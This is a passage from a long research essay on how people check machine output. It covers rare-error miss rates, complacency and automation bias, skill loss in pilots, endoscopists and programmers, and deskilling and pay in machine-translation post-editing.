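These miss rates differ enough to cancel out the benefit of having fewer items to find. Among 100,000 bags, an item that is in 1% of them appears 1,000 times, and an 8% miss rate means 80 are missed. An item that is in 0.15% of them appears 150 times, but a 73% miss rate means about 110 are missed. This is a worst case because I applied each group's average miss rate to a frequency at the edge of that group. Most of the ultra-rare items must have been rarer than 0.15%.

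A machine-translated draft might have a clumsy phrase in every paragraph and one missing "not" in 80 pages. The post-editor is alert and finds plenty of errors, but missing negations are still rare. If the next version of the software removes half the clumsy phrases, the edit rate will fall, but that rate doesn't measure whether she will notice the missing "not".

### Complacency, automation bias and fatigue

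The low-prevalence effect can occur without a machine, since the people in these experiments searched the pictures by themselves. When a machine produces the work, people can also miss errors through *complacency*, which is watching or checking a system less closely because it has been working well, or *automation bias*, which is following the machine's output instead of one's own judgment or other evidence. Fatigue, a loss of attention after long work, can occur whether a person or a machine produced the text.

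Complacency, automation bias or fatigue could cause the same missed error. Suppose the translator of the steamship memoir reaches *Le coffre était plein* after 300 good sentences. If she has stopped looking at the English, she is being complacent. If she looks at it and thinks of a travelling trunk, but leaves *coffre* because the software is usually right, she shows automation bias. If she is in the tenth hour of her working day and would have missed the word in her own draft too, she is tired.

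Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the first of these in a flight simulation. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

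After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Both groups had worked equally long, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the difference. It appeared when other tasks competed for their attention. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so the monitoring itself wasn't too hard.

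This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, although it is often taken as proof that people miss more errors when errors are rare. Some people in the steady condition had a routine that failed often. A fairer conclusion is that people stop watching a system once they have decided how far to trust it, and that having other tasks makes this worse. Ten years earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in "Ironies of Automation" that automation is hard to monitor.

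Post-editing looks more like the single-task condition, which should protect translators from this kind of complacency. A doctor who checks a clinical note while the next patient waits has less protection, and so does a developer who reviews one agent's code while three others are running.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links complacency and automation bias to different machine errors. The study examined the first failure after a run of correct advice. Missing advice exposes complacency, because the person was relying on the machine to point out the problem, while incorrect advice triggers automation bias. For example, a writer who overlooks a mistyped "pups" because the spell checker didn't underline it has been complacent, while one who accepts its wrong correction of a surname shows automation bias.

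A machine draft proposes a wording for every sentence, so a mistranslation is incorrect advice to the translator. Software that highlights doubtful passages can also fail to flag a mistranslation, which the translator may then miss by skipping the passages that weren't highlighted.

How much of the work the machine does also matters. In a pooled analysis of 18 experiments, more automation generally went with better performance while the machine was working (a rank correlation of +0.51, where +1 would be a perfect match). When the machine broke down and people had to do its task themselves, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34, from nine of the experiments). The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments comparing machines that only supplied information with machines that also chose an action, where the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. However, the individual results listed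 suggest that the −0.90 is based on only two of those six experiments.

Post-editing is on the riskier side of that line because a machine draft chooses the wording, whereas a dictionary supplies information. But the automation in these experiments broke down completely and people had to take over, so nobody had to notice a plausible error in output that kept arriving. The experiments are better evidence about a pilot whose autopilot disconnects than about a translator checking a draft that contains *le coffre*.

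### How bad an aid has to be before it does harm

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies of software that helps people detect or diagnose something, and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70%. Reliability mattered more when people had a lot to do, probably because they then depended more on the aid.

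Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids for yes-or-no decisions that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's decisions, but the 60% aid did not. This fits the threshold, although an aid that doesn't help isn't necessarily harmful. Other recent experiments have found that people with an aid perform well below the best its information would allow. A person who is right 80% of the time alone could reach 96% by always following an aid that is right 96% of the time, but can easily end up below that by overruling it on weak evidence.

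A translation agency can't conclude from the 70% threshold that seven sentences in ten have to be right. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right when both answers are equally likely, but it can't produce half of a correct translation. By the break-even formula, even a draft that is mostly wrong can save time. Whether the finished text is accurate is a separate question.

Wickens and Dixon found that the benefit of automation grew steadily with its reliability, which counts against any general claim that better automation makes the combined result worse. What happens in the invented example of the 4% draft is possible, but the evidence so far gives no reason to expect it with every software upgrade.

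### Errors that read well

In machine translation, the errors left in a good draft may also be harder to see. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed people a mixture of good and faulty translations and asked how much they trusted the system. Trust fell sharply after translations that read badly, and much less after ones that read well but had the wrong meaning. This pilot study measured trust and doesn't give a miss rate, but it suggests that readers use fluency as a clue to accuracy. That clue was more reliable when mistranslations were usually also badly written.

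In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019), students edited English-to-Japanese drafts from Google's neural system, and Yamada compared the results with those for older statistical software. The neural drafts were better, but students corrected a smaller share of the errors in them. Yamada attributes this to neural systems making errors like those of human translators, including the students. A student who would have misunderstood a sentence in the same way is unlikely to correct it. Experienced translators might do better, so the result may not apply to professionals.

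LLMs can also explain their answers, and these explanations can mislead people. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the likelihood that an LLM's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants had no source text to check against, so their task was more like reading a translation from a language they didn't know than like post-editing.

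Fluent errors can raise the miss rate even if the checker's attention never changes. Suppose she misses 2% of clumsy errors and 32% of fluent ones, and the 300 errors in the 30% draft include 270 clumsy ones and 30 fluent ones. She misses 5.4 + 9.6 = 15 on average, or 5%. A new system then removes 260 of the clumsy errors and none of the fluent ones. She now misses an average of 0.2 + 9.6 = 9.8 of the remaining 40, or almost 25%.

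She is exactly as good as before at finding each kind of error, and the finished text has improved from 15 errors to about ten, although someone who looked only at the miss rate would think she had become careless. The text would get worse only if her attention declined or the new system made more fluent errors than the old one. The second possibility is realistic, because a system that writes better sentences may turn some clumsy errors into fluent ones. If the new draft has 60 fluent errors, she misses about 19 of those alone.

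A manager can't tell from a rising miss rate whether post-editors need a break or a second opinion from someone who reads the source differently. Counting misses separately for each kind of error would help the manager tell which they need.

### Do laboratory results apply to paid work?

Most of the search experiments used untrained volunteers, which is a reason to doubt the results. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, therefore tested screeners who had just completed their training and found that they missed rare targets too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for radiologists, and for drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Training evidently doesn't remove the effect, but the study of new screeners couldn't test whether 20 years of experience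 would.

In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes an experiment that tested radiologists during their ordinary work by slipping selected cases into a hospital's normal flow of breast-screening images. Medical studies have found miss rates of around 20 or 30% in breast screening, and he suggests that something like half of those misses might be due to the rarity of cancer. His estimate is an extrapolation, since the researchers chose the cases for the experiment and did not intend them to measure the hospital's overall performance.

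Other figures from the workplace are harder to interpret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those rates include everything that makes the search hard, such as poor images or a well-hidden weapon, so they don't measure the effect of rarity alone.

Volunteers in a laboratory also have little to lose by missing a T, and incentives do affect how well people search. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets than equal rewards did. But when reward favored one target and frequency favored another, frequency had the stronger influence. Wolfe thinks people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this part of a search, so telling them that the rare target is important won't help much.

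Some critics object that the experimenters chose the error rates. The rates were if anything too high for medicine, since screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. They may be too low for translation, because even the software texts in Kanojia and colleagues' machine selection averaged more than one error for every two segments. Errors overall are not rare in such drafts, so translators working on them should worry more about rare *kinds* of error.

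It is also unclear how closely reading resembles searching a picture. A draft, like an X-ray image, stays on the screen until the checker moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts images that stay visible with older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for signals that appeared only briefly. Watching an autopilot is more like those experiments. But a searcher can leave part of a picture unexamined, whereas a conscientious post-editor reads every sentence and compares it with the source. Rarity may therefore affect her less than it affects someone looking for knives.

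The direct test would be to plant the same errors in machine translations at different rates, such as 30% and 2%, and measure what share of them professionals find. Nobody seems to have published such a test. QE4PE included planted errors, but its purpose was to test whether highlighting helps editors find them.

Agencies can roughly estimate a translator's miss rate without planting errors by having two translators check the same draft independently. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and ten are the same. The second translator found half of the first one's errors, so she probably finds about half of all errors. That would put the total at about 30, of which the first translator missed a third. The estimate will usually be too low, because if one translator misses a fluent error, the other is likely to miss it too.

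In the WMT judgments, post-edited translations had fewer errors overall than translations from scratch but slightly more major ones. This may mean that post-editors miss serious errors while fixing common ones, though the difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance.

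## Skill loss in people who supervise or correct machines

Catching errors takes skill as well as attention. The translator of the steamship memoir can correct *le coffre* only if she knows that a passenger's trunk is *une malle*. If years of working with machine drafts weaken such knowledge, or keep newcomers from gaining it, the people responsible for catching errors will miss more of them.

People call all of this "deskilling", but they mean different things by it. A translator who wrote good French from scratch ten years ago and now struggles to do so has lost a skill, which is *decay*. A student who has post-edited since her first term may never learn to write a good first version, which is *failure to acquire* a skill. A translator may also write more slowly than she used to but find errors faster. Her mix of skills has changed, and whether she is worse off depends on what her work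 demands. (The word can also mean redesigning a job so that it needs less skill, which can happen without any change in anyone's abilities.)

To show that a skill has decayed, researchers have to test the same people without the machine before and after a period of using it. Learners have no earlier skill to lose, so to show that they failed to acquire one, researchers have to compare learners who had the machine with learners who didn't. To show that people's mix of skills has changed, researchers have to test several skills. Ordinary workplace data can't replace any of these tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' records show how people use AI on a huge scale, but not what they are learning.

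### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons for expecting operators' skills to decay. It is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over in abnormal conditions.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. What remains is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
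2. Taking over is harder than ordinary operation. Something has probably gone wrong, so the operator has to find the fault and take unusual actions.
3. People keep a skill by using it. Without practice their control movements get clumsier and their knowledge gets harder to recall. They also learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result.
4. While the automation works, the operator isn't controlling the plant and gets none of this practice.

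The operator is therefore least prepared when the job demands the most skill. Bainbridge illustrates this with an operator who has to move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature settles. An inexperienced one overshoots, then corrects too far, and makes the temperature swing around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has only watched for years may do the same, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or her own corrections are causing the swings.

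A poor takeover doesn't prove that an operator's skills have decayed, because she may also not know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has been watching an automated plant lacks that feel when the alarm sounds, however well she has kept up her skills.

The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

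The premises don't hold everywhere. If shutting a plant down is cheap and simple, the system can do it automatically, and nobody has to take over. Employers can also let operators practice, for example by having them run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Simulators also help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

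People also keep practicing if the automation fails often. Bainbridge observes that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience in their normal work, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. By this reasoning, software that is imperfect by design should be better for its users' skills than reliable automation.

Friedrichsen applies the argument to AI in *AI and the ironies of automation*. He expects experts who only oversee AI agents to end up as beginners, though he concedes that the decline isn't visible yet. He now has to look up programming details he once knew by heart, but he blames a full schedule that leaves him little time to code with or without AI. His example therefore supports the premise that skills fade without practice, but it isn't evidence about AI.

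### Airline pilots without their computers

Pilots are a good test of the argument because airliners have been highly automated for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next.

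The researchers tested hand-flying separately from the thinking that goes with it. In the hand-flying test, pilots followed a route supplied by the computer, first with the autopilot on, then by hand with a display that showed them how to move the controls, then by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying by hand with only the basic instruments, but all 16 did it fairly well. During the arrival phase, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in five of 48 cases in each hand-flying condition, compared with one of 48 on autopilot. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Pilots had more trouble holding the right speed when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they were off by more than ten knots in 12 of 32 cases.

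The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer. They flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing using radio beacons and paper charts. They had all trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
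| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Turn to the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot made none of the errors that Casner and colleagues recorded. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, as the first two rows show, but they often failed to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

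The researchers also gave the pilots three faulty instruments, after secretly switching off the system that warns of such faults. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters and 12 left their assigned altitude. The pilots had more trouble working out which instrument to believe and acting on that decision than noticing the fault. Those whose airlines had them practise such faults did no better than the rest.

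These results change the third premise. Bainbridge put manual control first among the skills that fade, but the pilots' manual control had declined only a little, while their ability to keep track of the flight had declined more. Casner and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their instrument-flying control skills, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations were much worse.

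The 2014 study has no such earlier measurement. Each pilot took part on a single day, and the only evidence that they were once better at navigating is their recollection of their training, so some may never have been good at it. The 1971 study makes decay the more likely explanation, although its pilots had stopped flying altogether, while the airline pilots in the 2014 study flew about 600 hours a year.

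Standard procedure requires airline pilots to check the computer's courses against a chart and its descent points against their own rough calculation, which should have kept the pilots in practice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them what they were thinking about, to find out how closely they were following the flight. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the computer's work and so lost the skill. Alternatively, they may have been less attentive that day, which would cause errors even in pilots whose skills were intact.

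### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings were wrong for less than a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with weaker protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling back on the stick. The captain, who had been on a rest break, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. None of the three pilots identified the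 stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The accident closely matches Bainbridge's description of a takeover. The automation handed over control when flying had become difficult, and the pilots, who had been supervising, had to work out what was wrong while controlling the aircraft. But the BEA found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height, so their lack of these particular skills was not skill loss.

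The report also describes causes that had little to do with skill. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no display showed this clearly. The display that shows pilots how to move the controls disappeared and reappeared, and at times it may have encouraged them to pull up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and returned when the speed rose, so lowering the nose could set it off again. The crew was also startled and coordinated badly.

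For their third fault, Casner and colleagues gave pilots a similar problem by making all the airspeed readings wrong. Fifteen of the 16 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times before they solved the problem. But 14 lowered the nose at the first warning. The pilots were rested, expected something to happen in a simulator, and had probably heard of Air France 447. The comparison suggests that misleading airspeeds can bring most experienced crews close to a stall, and that recovery depends heavily on what they do in the next few seconds. Nobody had measured the Air France pilots' skills beforehand, so it is impossible to say how much they had lost to automation.

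### Colonoscopy with and without an aid

A doctor who uses a detection aid stays more active than a pilot on autopilot. In a colonoscopy, the doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspected polyps on the screen, but the doctor still has to steer, look and decide. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, the most important type of precancerous polyp.

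Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the details. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145.

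The review's main objection is that the study was not randomised, so detection rates could have fallen because of the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients. The mix matters a lot. According to The Hospitalist, being 60 or older multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 3.6, whereas exposure to AI multiplied them by 0.69. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. The rate fell at all four centres, although by very different amounts, so one unusual hospital can't be the whole explanation.

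A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had the aid, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the different findings don't come from rival research groups. The researchers in Norway measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

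| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the aid. After it was removed, their rate still looked better than at the start, but the improvement disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for the patients' characteristics. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

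The trial doesn't rule out a decline among experienced doctors. The odds ratio for their finding a polyp afterwards, compared with before, has a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The low end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the aid, perhaps because some disliked it. If they paid little attention to it, they had little reason to become dependent on it.

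Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they used AI for others, while the Norwegians did theirs after the AI was no longer available. If both results are right, the effect may be temporary, which would make it a change in how doctors look at the screen rather than a loss of the ability to recognise polyps. Other researchers have found that doctors' eyes move around the image less when the software is on, and that habit could carry over into an unaided examination the next day. Doctors would still miss polyps because of it, but a bad habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

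Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, published in 2026, in which doctors' detection rates without the aid did not fall after it was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before, while weaker ones did not. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so this study can't isolate the effect of AI either. None of the three studies closely replicates another. Together they make a large, permanent loss among experienced doctors look unlikely, but they don't settle whether doctors look less carefully on days when the aid is off.

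The results for trainees are harder to interpret. After adjustment, the inexperienced Norwegians had not improved between the phase before the aid's introduction and the phase after its removal, although these were on average 17 months apart and they might have been expected to improve with practice. The aid may have held back their learning, or they may already have reached their plateau, but nobody can tell which without a group that never used the aid. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with an aid did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but it compared only six people.

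### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly with a randomised trial of 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

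The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap likely arose because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. They made a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved the concepts that make Trio different from ordinary Python. A programmer who forgets to wait for an operation to finish gets a warning, has to find out what it means, and remembers it. She doesn't see that warning if the assistant's code runs the first time.

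Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
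| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The participants who handed debugging over to the AI assistant were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask good questions may learn more with or without AI. Because the trial randomised only access to the assistant, it supports the conclusion that access reduced learning on average, but not that asking for explanations would have prevented this in the other participants.

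The trial also measured very early learning, since the quiz came straight after the tasks. The participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it for a job. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the trial, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The participants failed to acquire one new skill but didn't lose their general ability to program. A one-hour experiment can't show whether a beginner who learns everything this way ends up a weaker programmer after five years.

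Learning experiments in other subjects have had similar results. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, AI repeatedly improves the work people do with it but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending heavily on how they use it. *Generative AI at Work*, a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is one exception. Workers who had been using an AI assistant remained faster even when it was out of service, perhaps because its suggestions had shown them good answers they could remember and reuse.

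### Does constant correction keep people in practice?

Bainbridge's remark about frequent alarms suggests that translators are at less risk of losing their skills than pilots. A post-editor spends all day reading the source text, comparing it with the draft, deciding whether differences matter and fixing errors, rather than waiting months for the machine to fail. If practice preserves skill, she should remain good at these tasks. She may even improve, because she handles more text than a colleague who translates from scratch and so meets more vocabulary and more kinds of error.

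She gets much less practice at writing the first version. A translator who starts with an empty page has to decide where the French sentence begins, which idea becomes the verb, and whether to keep an image or replace it. Two Italians translated the sentence about inland waterways, but only the one who worked without a draft practised building a sentence.

Post-editors can do far less composing than people who write from scratch. Suppose a post-editor gets through 6,000 words a day and makes edits amounting to 8% of them, the rate Minder and colleagues measured for people with a background in translation or linguistics. That is about 480 edits, many of them to a single word. A colleague who writes 2,000 words from scratch does a third as much comparing but chooses every word and the word order.

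Bad drafts leave more composing to do, so someone who rewrites drafts every day as heavily as the *Oryx and Crake* translators did still practises most of a translator's skills. As drafts improve, post-editors get less of this practice, and their work becomes more like supervising reliable automation. Any protection that correcting errors gives against skill loss therefore lasts only while the machine keeps making enough of them.

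Practice also needs feedback, which Bainbridge considered as necessary as using the skill. An operator who turns a valve too far sees the temperature swing, and a programmer whose code is wrong often gets an error message. A post-editor who overlooks *le coffre* usually gets no feedback. Unless a reviser or reader tells her, she may miss the same kind of error for years and believe she is good at finding errors. Repairing a sentence she knows is wrong is better practice, because she can see whether the new version works.

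Someone who gets worse at writing translations may also get worse at judging them, because to reject a fluent sentence she often has to think of a better one. If *la malle* no longer comes to mind, *le coffre* looks fine. The pilots give some reason to worry, since many of them supervised a navigation computer for a living and still navigated badly without it. But they rarely had to correct the computer, whereas a post-editor has to write at least a few words of her own on nearly every page.

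*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites a study by Kohen-Vacs and others in which undergraduates did significantly worse at finding and correcting errors in AI-written code than at programming tasks set by their instructors. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that using AI had harmed the students. But it does suggest that courses have to teach students to correct code as well as write it if correcting will be most of their work after they graduate.

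### What is known about translators

There is very little long-term evidence on whether translators lose skill. Most studies of post-editing compare people working with and without a draft over a few hours or days, so they measure its effect on the text and the time taken. Even Terribile's two and a half years of company records measure speed on the job, not whether the same people could translate as well unaided at the end as at the beginning.

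The evidence on students is indirect too. If Yamada is right that students overlook errors they would have made themselves, a student may need to become a fairly good translator before she can post-edit well. But all his students edited drafts, and he had no comparison group that had learned without drafts, so the experiment can't show whether post-editing slows learning.

Translators' own accounts aren't a substitute for tests. The complaints about losing the first draft in Jiménez-Crespo's survey show which part of the work those translators value, but not whether their writing has got worse. People can also misjudge how machines affect their work, like the *DivEMT* translators who wrongly believed that drafts had slowed them down. A translator could also fail to notice a slow decline in her own writing, particularly if she no longer writes without a draft.

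A useful study would have translators work from scratch on comparable texts once a year, and separately test how many planted errors they find in a draft. Readers who don't know which year each translation comes from could rate it. Falling ratings would indicate a changed mix of skills if the translators still found as many errors, and decay if they found fewer. Translators who choose post-editing may differ from those who avoid it, so the study would have to compare each person with her own earlier work and follow a group that rarely post-edits over the same years. Companies already hold some of the data. In Terribile's records, about a fifth of the linguists who translated from scratch also post-edited, and a company could check whether their speed and revision scores on unaided jobs changed as post-editing took up more of their time.

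## Whether correction work needs less skill and earns less

A job can come to need less skill while the person doing it stays just as skilled. If an agency stops buying translations and starts buying corrections, its French translator knows as much French as before, but the agency may decide that someone who knows less could now do the work. It may also decide to pay her less. Pay can fall for reasons unrelated to skill, so lower pay doesn't prove that the work needs less skill, though people often treat it as proof.

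### Braverman's thesis

Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, gave the classic account of deskilled jobs in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate planning work from doing it, so that a few people plan and the rest carry out small tasks that need less skill. This makes the workers who do those tasks cheaper and easier to replace. He built on the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage's observation that an employer who hires one all-round craftsman pays all day for the rarest skill the job requires, even when the work is simple.

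Suppose a translation takes ten hours, and only two of them need a specialist who charges €60 an hour. Someone who charges €25 an hour could do the other eight. The employer pays €600 if the specialist does everything, but €320 if the work is split, with €120 going to the specialist and €200 to the other worker. If software does the simpler eight hours of work instead, the employer pays €120 plus the price of the software.

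The specialist's two hours are no easier in this example, and her work is harder on average because the simple hours have gone. Braverman's thesis therefore describes post-editing well only if the machine does the demanding part of translation and people do the simple part.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* argues that translation now takes less skill because AI took over the creative work of conveying meaning in another language and left translators with routine, fragmented tasks. In software, by contrast, AI took over typing the code, so experienced developers spend more of their time on design and coordination.

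Fragmentation is the part of this argument that fits Braverman best. In *Proposal for a Triple Bottom Line for Translation Automation and Sustainability*, Moorkens, Castilho and colleagues (2024) describe platforms that divide a text among translators and control how they communicate, so that both the portions and the people become interchangeable. They accept that this makes business sense in the short term. But dividing the work makes each task smaller without making it easier to do well. A post-editor who receives only 50 sentences of the memoir may never learn that the passenger is on a ship, and without that context she can't tell that *le coffre* is wrong, however good her French is.

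Deskilled work doesn't have to be badly paid. Latin American Literature Today compares AI translation to Henry Ford's assembly line, where skilled mechanics became line workers. So many of them left that annual turnover approached 400%. To keep his workers, Ford raised the pay from $2.34 for a nine-hour day to $5.00 for an eight-hour day, which more than doubled the hourly rate.

### Revision or a form of translation

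The argument for paying less for post-editing is that the machine has already translated the text, so the post-editor is a reviser, who mostly reads and only occasionally writes. In *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, do Carmo and Moorkens reject this view but concede that the arguments for it are strong. Several studies show that post-editors, like revisers, spend most of their time pausing rather than typing.

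Their main reply is that a reviser receives a finished translation from someone who took responsibility for it, while a post-editor receives suggestions and takes responsibility herself. She must decide whether to accept each sentence, repair it or delete it and retranslate, and a mediocre draft can take longer to read than a good or a hopeless one. She also needs to know what kinds of mistake the software tends to make, which a translator working without it doesn't need to know. They conclude that machine translation calls for more specialised translators.

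They also point out that companies often have a second translator revise the post-edited text. Companies dislike paying for revision twice, so this practice suggests that they regard post-editing as translation, whatever they call it when they set the rate. The industry also usually calls it translation when a translator repairs an old human translation from a database, but revision when she makes the same repair to a machine draft.

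Even if post-editing is revision, it doesn't necessarily need less skill, though both sides seem to assume it would. Revising a good translation is quick because a competent person has already done most of the work, but the reviser still has to recognise that person's mistakes. Correction time depends on how hard the average sentence is, but the reviser must be skilled enough to get the hardest one right. For example, a draft with 99 easy sentences and one hard one takes little time to correct, but it still needs someone who can correct the hard one.

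### Correcting a medical text

The instructions for a clinical trial may include the sentence "Investigators must report serious adverse events within 24 hours." In a trial, an event is *serious* if it has certain consequences, such as death or a stay in hospital, and *severe* if it is intense. A bad migraine at home can be severe without being serious, while a night in hospital is serious even if the symptoms are mild. French uses *grave* for serious and *sévère* for severe.

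Suppose the machine draft mistakenly has *événements indésirables sévères*. A good current system may well avoid this mistake, but if it doesn't, the French still reads fluently, and a doctor who follows it could fail to report a patient who spent a night in hospital. Correcting it means replacing one word in a 12-word sentence, an edit rate of about 8%.

The correction took three seconds, so measured by effort it was light revision. But a reviser with excellent French and no medical training would probably leave *sévères* alone, so do Carmo and Moorkens are right about the knowledge required here. The 25% threshold doesn't support their case, though, because this repair counts as mere editing under it.

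Other sentences in medical texts take much less skill to correct. European regulators prescribe the wording of many standard warnings in patient leaflets, such as the one about keeping medicines away from children. Anyone, or a piece of software, can compare the draft with the official sentence. An employer could save money by giving such sentences to lower-paid staff, but someone with medical knowledge would have to decide which sentences are safe to hand over, because the sentence about serious events looks just as routine.

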